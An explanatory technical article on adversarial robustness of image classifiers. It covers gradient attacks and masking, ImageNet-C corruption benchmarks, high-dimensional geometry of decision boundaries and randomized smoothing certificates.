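# Image corruption benchmarks as evidence that adversarial robustness is genuine

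## What are adversarial robustness, gradient masking and corruption benchmarks?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label such as "panda" or "fire truck". Researchers mostly test classifiers on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The most common version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 has much smaller images in ten categories. Modern networks label most ordinary test images correctly, but an attacker can often fool them by changing an image slightly. An image changed so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too faint for a person to notice.

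Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are ways of training a network or cleaning its inputs that should make it resist such changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says that most of them are soon shown to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Much of the trouble comes from how researchers test a defense. They run an attack, a program that searches near each test image for an adversarial example, and count the images for which it finds none. The attack usually follows the model's gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as that pixel changes. An attack may find nothing because no adversarial example exists near the image, or because the defense made the gradient unreliable and the search missed one, and the reported result is the same in both cases.

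Researchers would like a quick way to tell genuine adversarial robustness from gradient masking. One candidate is a corruption benchmark, a fixed set of test images with noise, blur, fog and similar damage that isn't aimed at any particular model.

### Worst case and average case

A claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do, since an attacker who could replace the whole image would always succeed. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a norm. Under the l-infinity norm, a budget of 8 lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale (about 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale). Under the l2 norm, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

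Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Genuine adversarial robustness is stronger, because it requires that no misclassified input exist within the budget, whether or not an attack could find one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) likewise say in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a model is safe only when the attack space contains no adversarial sample, and that the failure of every known gradient method does not establish this.

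Corruption robustness is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it for a classifier $f$, images $x$ with true labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

The formula reads most easily from the inside. Pick a corruption $c$, apply it to the images, and record the share that the classifier gets right. Then average that share over corruptions, giving more weight to those that occur more often in the world. Beside it the same authors print a common formula for adversarial robustness, with $b$ as the budget:

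$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Taken literally, this describes an attacker who must choose one change $\delta$ and add it to every image, because the minimum stands outside the probability. The attacker whom the literature has in mind is stronger and picks a fresh $\delta$ for each image. The quantity of interest is then

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le b\big)$$

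*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in terms of the error set $E$, the set of all inputs that the model misclassifies. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside $E$. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image is further than the budget $\epsilon$ from the nearest point of $E$, or $\mathbb{P}[d(x,E)>\epsilon]$. Both definitions assume that the corruption or perturbation does not change the true label.

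An average is much easier to measure than a worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples usually suffice for an average, but not for a worst case. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure and will probably report that the system never fails, but an adversary needs only one input that makes it fail. Trying every possible perturbation would find the worst case but is infeasible for images, and Ford and colleagues note that computing it exactly means solving an NP-hard problem (one with no known efficient general method) at every test point. Researchers therefore approximate the worst case by searching for it.

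### How a gradient attack searches

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. They start from the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label, and ask, for each image, how large an allowed change can make it:

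$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes within the budget. Their measure of a model's vulnerability is the average of this maximum over all images. PGD searches for the maximum one image at a time. With an l-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Add a small random change to the image, inside the budget, so that repeated runs begin at different places.
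2. Run the model on the result and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the budget or out of the valid range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the model now gives a wrong label.

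Steps 2 to 4 make up a single update rule, in which $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\Pi$ is the projection:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\right)$$

For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and the budget is 8, the value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of the full budget.

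A model's measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defense, through adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Their main CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps of size 2, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the share of images for which the model is robust, and a better search could lower it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain that a given attack finds the most adversarial example available.

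There is still some reason to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. But they ran these tests on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, whose gradients did point towards higher loss, and a defense can stop a network's gradients from doing so.

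### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead attacks to the adversarial examples that exist, so measured robustness comes out too high. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also contains an early demonstration that masking does not protect a model. The paper attacked a network defended by defensive distillation, which trains a network so that infinitesimal changes to the input hardly change its output. Attacks that used the defended network's own gradient failed. The attackers then trained a substitute network to imitate the defended network's answers and used the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples. The defended network misclassified them, which showed that it still had adversarial examples that attacks using its own gradient had missed.

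*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the terms now used to describe gradient masking. It uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defense's design necessarily causes, and distinguishes shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. It also provides a method for overcoming each type.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of non-differentiable steps or numerical instability. JPEG preprocessing is the standard example. The defender compresses and decompresses each picture before classifying it, hoping to remove the small adversarial change while leaving the panda recognizable. JPEG compression describes small blocks of the picture as mixtures of wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a coarse grid, which ruins the gradient. If the grid has steps of 10, strengths of 43, 43.1 and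 44 all round to 40. Small changes in the input don't change the output, so the derivative is zero, except at points such as 45, where the output jumps and no derivative exists. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in quantized networks, which store their numbers at reduced precision. The PGD update uses the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero, so the image stays where it started. The attack then fails on every picture that the model classified correctly at the start.

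Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write $g$ for the compression step and $f$ for the classifier, so that the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. A defender wants $g(x)$ to look like $x$, since otherwise the classifier would suffer, and a function whose output resembles its input behaves roughly like the identity, whose derivative is 1. So the attacker runs the real compression on the forward pass and pretends, when computing the gradient, that it was not there:

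$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In practice, the attacker compresses the current image, computes which pixel changes would increase the classifier's error on the compressed version, and applies those changes to the uncompressed one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The approximation should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

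Their attacks targeted five input transformations for ImageNet classifiers, the best of which had kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack its proposers tried. BPDA defeated JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction using the identity as its approximation. The two strongest transformations rebuild the picture from randomly kept pixels or from patches of other pictures. Because they are random as well as non-differentiable, defeating them required both BPDA and the averaging method described next. The attack reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget its proposers had considered.

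Stochastic gradients arise when a defense makes random choices at test time. One such defense resizes each picture by a random amount and pads it with zeros at random positions. An attacker who computes a gradient for one draw optimizes against a version of the model that will not occur again. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT): sample many transformations $t$, compute a gradient for each, and follow the average. For $k$ sampled transformations $t_1,\dots,t_k$ the method rests on the identity

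$$\nabla_x\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(t_i(x))\right)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

which says that the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients. The defense's proposers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own best attack and had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. With EOT Athalye and colleagues brought accuracy to 0.0%, even counting an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten. Against another random defense, which switches off some of the network's internal units, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

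Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defenses "purify" the image with an optimization loop before classifying it, and the gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than a millionth of a billionth, and fifty factors of 2 multiply to more than a million billion. Athalye and colleagues propose reparameterization for this case. The attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the purifier $g$ leaves the image unchanged, $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ using a gradient that doesn't pass through the loop.

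### The 2018 case study

To learn how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within the budget and rules set in each defense's paper.

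| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Data | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG and others) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
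| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets differ from row to row, so the table does not rank the defenses. The figures are for each defense alone, although some of the original papers combined theirs with adversarial training. PixelDefend counts as "completely" broken because its 9% accuracy is about what random guessing among ten classes would give. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It replaces each image with a similar one drawn by a generative network. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist among the images this network can generate, so a perfect version of the defense would let them through. The actual version is imperfect and accidentally distorts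 many of them, and the practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

Thermometer encoding shows how much gradient masking can inflate a robustness score. It recodes each pixel value as a row of ones followed by zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), a discrete step that ordinary gradient attacks cannot differentiate through. In its original evaluation, the encoding scored 50% accuracy alone and 80% with adversarial training, against an attack adapted to the discrete inputs. BPDA reduced these scores to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves more than 30%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust while raising its reported score.

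Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that the proposers of adversarial training had claimed for it, and they found none of their warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Their result of 47% is also close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured themselves. The sample is small and comes from one conference in one year, so "seven in nine" is not an estimate of the rate among defenses generally. It does show that peer review and a stated effort at strong attacks did not keep gradient masking out of the accepted defenses. Athalye and colleagues, and later Carlini and colleagues, recommend testing each defense with an adaptive attack, designed specifically for that defense with full knowledge of how it works. Designing one takes skill and time, and although a single successful attack refutes a defense, no number of failed attacks can prove that it works.

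Masking still occurs. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines a modern relative of the JPEG defense, in which a learned compression network cleans the image. Replacing that network's gradient with random noise gave comparable results, which suggests that the real gradient was hardly guiding the attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces a case of unintended masking. Networks trained to read ballots became so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the limits of floating-point arithmetic then made the gradient zero. A modified loss function restored the attack. The repairs from 2018 are also still in use. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a new defense and includes both BPDA and EOT in its evaluation to rule out masking.

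### ImageNet-C and its scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure how well classifiers cope with the ordinary damage that cameras, weather and file formats do to pictures. They regarded this as separate from adversarial robustness. A common corruption, in their sense, is a change such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression that is not designed to fool any model. They wrote programs for 15 corruption types in four groups, each with five levels of severity, from barely visible to extreme. Applying these 75 settings to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images yields 3.75 million test pictures. Where possible, the programs vary the damage between pictures, for example by generating a different fog pattern for each one. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to CIFAR-10. The public ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and this compression causes some problems of its own.

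A network tested on the benchmark should not have trained on its corruptions, because the benchmark measures how a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before. Training on fog and motion blur, for example, would inflate the network's score. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, as well as the usual cropping and mirroring. They ask researchers to state whether they trained on the benchmark's corruptions. For tuning, they supply four extra types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

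Scoring has to deal with the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides objects more than a change of brightness does, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard types dominate. So Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a fixed reference, AlexNet, the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition helped start the rise of deep learning. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

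$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}\right)\Big/\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}\right)$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, has these values:

| Group | Corruption errors of ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
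| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 |

The 15 entries add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding, since each entry may be off by as much as half a point. On average across the corruptions, ResNet-50 makes a little over three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, and 57% as many when only the brightness changes.

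A low mCE can simply reflect a better classifier. ResNet-50 errs on 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet on 43.5%, so ResNet-50 starts well ahead before any damage. To separate the two effects Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)\right)\Big/\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)\right)$$

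ResNet-50 averages 105.0 on these, which means that it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. The difference matters when the model is a defense, because a defense often changes clean accuracy as well. Other researchers, including Ford and colleagues, skip the reference network and report plain accuracy averaged over the five severities.

### A measurement without gradients

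Ford and colleagues proposed also using such benchmarks as a "sanity check" for adversarial defenses. The images are corrupted once, without reference to any model, and the tester counts the classifier's mistakes on them. This requires no gradients. If the classifier first compresses its input as a JPEG, for example, the rounding step still has a derivative of zero, but the test never uses that derivative. Gradient masking can inflate a score under PGD, which depends both on the model's predictions and on whether its gradients help the search find mistakes. It cannot inflate a corruption score, because that depends only on the predictions.

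Ford and colleagues add that corruption robustness is much easier to measure. This is mainly because counting errors on corrupted images estimates the quantity the tester wants, up to ordinary sampling error, whereas after a PGD attack it is always possible that a better search would have found more errors. The benchmark still takes a lot of computing, since there are 3.75 million pictures to classify. However, a corruption score reflects how often random damage moves an image into the error set, while a claim of adversarial robustness concerns how close that set comes to the clean image. The check can work only if that frequency has some bearing on that distance.

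## Why would errors in random noise say anything about worst-case perturbations?

The error rate in random noise is related to the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, but the relation depends on the shape of the error set. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, each quantity determines the other. If the boundary can have any shape, a network may make almost no errors in noise and still have an adversarial example very close to the clean image. The case for the corruption test therefore depends largely on how flat the boundaries of real networks are.

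### The half-space model

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image $x_0$ correctly. Its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, is a flat plane. Noise does not change the true label, so the classifier is wrong at every point on the other side of the plane. These points form the error set, which is a half-space. Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the plane and $u$ the vector of length 1 pointing from $x_0$ straight toward the plane.

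Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Write $\xi$ for all these numbers together. The noisy image $x_0+\xi$ is an error exactly when the noise moves it at least $d$ in the direction $u$, that is, when $u\cdot\xi\ge d$. Since $u$ has length 1, the quantity $u\cdot\xi$ is itself normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, the error rate in noise is

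$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(u\cdot\xi\ge d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative whenever $\mu$ is below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with an error rate of $\mu=0.01$ under noise of $\sigma=0.1$, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a typical noisy copy is $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.54$ away. If 1% of random changes of that length cause an error, some change more than 20 times shorter also causes one. Spread evenly over the image, the shorter change would alter each pixel value by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

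The distance grows slowly as errors become rarer. For a flat boundary and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives these values:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

A network can therefore classify nearly every noisy copy of an image correctly and still have errors close to the original. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very strong noise, with $\sigma=0.6$, the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A change of length 5 is almost invisible on an ImageNet picture.

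The formula also turns a claim of robustness into a prediction about noise. Suppose an undefended network's nearest error is at distance 0.1 from some image, and a defense's developers claim to have moved it to 0.5. With a flat boundary and $\sigma=0.1$, the error rate in noise should fall from 16% to less than one in a million. If it stays at 16%, either the boundary has not moved or it is not flat. This reasoning led Ford and colleagues to measure the error rates of several published defenses in noise.

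### Where the factor of twenty comes from

The gap between 0.23 and 5.54 comes from the number of dimensions. Each pixel value adds about $\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the noise, so the length grows like $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. Only the component along $u$ moves the image towards or away from the boundary, and its typical size stays at $\sigma$ as $n$ grows. In the CIFAR-10 example, noise of length 5.54 typically moves the image only about 0.1 in that direction, and the rest of the noise is perpendicular to $u$. In three dimensions, noise of the same scale has a typical length of only 0.17, so the nearest error, still at 0.23, would be further away than most of the noisy points.

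Ford and colleagues also give a geometric picture. In high dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie close to a sphere around the clean image, here with radius 5.54, and the boundary is a plane that cuts off part of the sphere. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies very near any equator one draws. A plane that cuts off 1% of the surface therefore passes close to the centre, at a distance of about 4% of the radius.

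Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had earlier studied how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. If the boundary is flat, a random step in $n$ dimensions moves the image toward it by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the step's length, so the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the shortest distance. For VGG-F, an ImageNet network, this factor is about 400. Random noise strong enough to make the network label a cauliflower "artichoke" was plainly visible.

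Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor is then $\sqrt{n/m}$, so an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see. They tested this prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 random samples for each. For subspaces ranging from the whole space down to a hundredth of its dimensions, the measured distance was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. This is good evidence that the boundaries are fairly flat, although all of these subspaces are much larger than a single random direction, the case most like a noise test. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds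 of noise, including sparse and correlated noise, and found that its bounds accurately predicted the robustness of deep networks.

A tester therefore learns very little about adversarial robustness from noise no longer than the attacker's budget. A useful test needs noise many times longer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers linear regression with Gaussian data, where the gap between performance under random perturbations and ordinary performance shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, but the gap under adversarial perturbations does not. The half-space model suggests why, since a random change of fixed length moves the input less and less in the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the dimension grows.

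### How closely real networks follow the line

Ford and colleagues checked how far neural networks, which are not linear, depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise scale. They did this for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, networks trained with noise augmentation, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. Most results were close to the predicted line.

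The agreement is looser than it may appear in the plots. Each point is the median of 50 images, which hides variation between images. PGD searched only up to a distance of 1, so the plots cannot show larger distances. It can also miss the nearest error, so its distances are upper bounds. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, with errors further away than its noise results predicted. Noise augmentation raised the tolerated noise scale more than adversarial training did, but raised the distance to the nearest error less, so a defense can improve one proportionally more than the other. The adversarially trained MNIST network is a known exception to the whole pattern.

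Ford and colleagues also give figures for individual images. They state the first two predictions in the table below. The third comes from putting their reported error rate into the formula.

| Image | Noise scale | Error rate in noise | Predicted distance | Distance found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image that noise turns into a "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda that noise turns into a "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |
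| Second CIFAR-10 image | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

The first row is inconsistent. At that noise scale, an error rate of 0.21% gives a distance of about 0.115, while a distance of 0.081 would correspond to an error rate of 2.1%, so one of the published numbers is probably a mistake. Either way, the error PGD found was farther away than the model predicts.

The panda image is a more serious problem. The distance of 0.189 comes from a targeted attack, which looks for one chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, made the network answer "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. If the region labelled "indri" were a half-space, about 38% of noisy copies would fall into it. Ford and colleagues give the noise error rate only for "miniature poodle", so we can't tell whether noise often reaches the "indri" region or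 almost always misses it. The half-space model does well on medians over many images but can be far off for a single image.

An experiment on the second CIFAR-10 image supports the model without using gradients for the crucial step. Ford and colleagues averaged many errors they had found by adding random noise. If the error set is a half-space, the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary should cancel, leaving the shift towards the boundary that all the errors share. The averaged image was misclassified at a distance of 0.33 from the clean image, while typical noisy copies at this noise scale lie at about 2.8.

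They also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. In the slices for the frog and panda images, the error found with noise and the error found with PGD lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. But in a slice through two noise errors, the boundary does not come near the clean image, and in another slice, the PGD error and the noise error belong to different wrong classes.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

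The half-space model is an approximation for real networks, but one related statement holds for any error set whatever. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem that *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) traces to work by Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. Let $E$ be the error set and $\mu$ the share of noisy copies of $x_0$ that fall in it. Then, for every distance $r\ge0$,

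$$\mathbb{P}\big[d(x_0+\xi,E)\le r\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r/\sigma\big)$$

The left side is the share of noisy copies that lie within $r$ of an error. The right side equals one half when $r=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So if $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is the same expression as in the half-space formula. With $\mu=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 0.40.

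In the older and more familiar isoperimetric theorem, the best shape for enclosing a given area with the shortest boundary is a circle. When Gaussian probability replaces area, the best shape is a half-space, so any other error set with the same probability has at least as many noisy copies near it. For example, if the 1% of errors were split equally between two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image, about 80% of noisy copies would be within 0.23 of an error, instead of 50%.

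*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses this inequality to derive a limit on the robustness that any classifier can achieve on certain idealized distributions of images. Ford and colleagues applied the inequality to noisy copies of a single photograph, because their distribution is known exactly, unlike that of real photographs. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy, and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the medians were close to the largest value that the inequality allows. They conclude that adversarial training moved errors away from noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

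This result also gives a strict test of an attack. If the median distance that PGD finds from noisy copies is clearly larger than $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, PGD must have missed closer errors, because the true median distance to the nearest error cannot exceed this bound for any deterministic classifier. A median below the bound doesn't show whether PGD found the nearest errors, since the inequality gives no lower bound on the distance to an error.

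The inequality also concerns noisy images, whereas a claim of adversarial robustness concerns the clean one. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. With $\sigma=0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this ball. A typical noisy copy, at 5.54 from the clean image, would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, not the 0.23 that a flat boundary would give. A positive error rate in noise therefore does not prove that the clean image has an adversarial example nearby without the additional assumption that the boundary is roughly flat.

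### Errors that noise almost never finds

The opposite failure matters more for the corruption test, because it would let a vulnerable network pass. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere except inside a small ball of radius 0.05, whose centre lies 0.1 from the clean image. The nearest error is 0.05 away, so any attacker with a larger l2 budget can succeed. Random noise of any strength can land in the ball only if it points within 30 degrees of the ball's centre. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in $10^{900}$ is that close. No feasible number of noisy samples would reveal the problem, and the network's measured accuracy in noise would be 100%.

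Making the noise weaker doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the direction of the perturbation. A classifier can also have adversarial examples even if it makes no errors on ordinary test images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses a theorem under which this can happen purely because of how the classes are arranged in image space.

A large error set can lie close to an image and still rarely be hit by noise. Suppose the half-space in the earlier example is replaced by a ball of radius 66 whose nearest point is also 0.23 from the clean image. The ball's radius is more than ten times the length of a typical noise vector, and its surface would look almost flat near the image. But the surface curves away slightly in each of about 3,000 sideways directions, and noise moves the image in all of them at once. The noise must therefore move the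 image about 0.47 towards the ball to cause an error, instead of 0.23, and the error rate falls from 1% to less than two in a million. If the boundary curves around the image instead, the error rate is higher than for the half-space.

Proofs that allow for curved boundaries need strict conditions. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. They could not measure the radius directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices. The boundaries looked nearly straight, except at corners where the regions of different classes met. Curvature estimates from some of these slices satisfied the condition for subspaces with a thousandth as many dimensions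 as the full space, which supports the theory for subspaces of that size but not for a single direction.

More recent measurements make isolated pockets like the small ball look unlikely in ordinary networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest error to each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They then searched for the nearest error at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. Finally, they sampled random directions in the space between these and measured the distance to the boundary.

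The distances to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. They conclude that errors lie close to the image throughout large, continuous subspaces, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. In the networks they tested, adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further away.

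This supports the half-space model but does not establish it. Fifty dimensions are a small part of 3,072, and an attack chose them because the boundary was closest in those directions. The boundary also curved more within these subspaces than within random ones, and at every measured point it curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Most importantly, the networks were all either standard or adversarially trained. A new defense might produce a boundary with a quite different shape, and we would most like to know the shape for networks whose gradients an attack cannot follow.

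### A guarantee for the classifier that votes

Randomized smoothing avoids the question of shape by changing the classifier. It turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which makes many copies of an image with different Gaussian noise, uses $f$ to label each copy, and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the method. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible from the noise results alone.

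In the simplest form there are two classes. If $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of $x$, then $g$ gives the same label to every image within an l2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The proof asks how many votes an attacker can take away.

1. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$.
2. All that is known about $f$ is that it gives the winning label to a share $p$ of the original cloud. The attacker gains most if the other share, $1-p$, lies where the shifted cloud is densest compared with the original one.
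3. For Gaussian noise, this comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst possible arrangement is therefore a half-space whose boundary is at right angles to $\delta$.
4. In that worst case, the winning label keeps a share $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$ of the votes. This is more than half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

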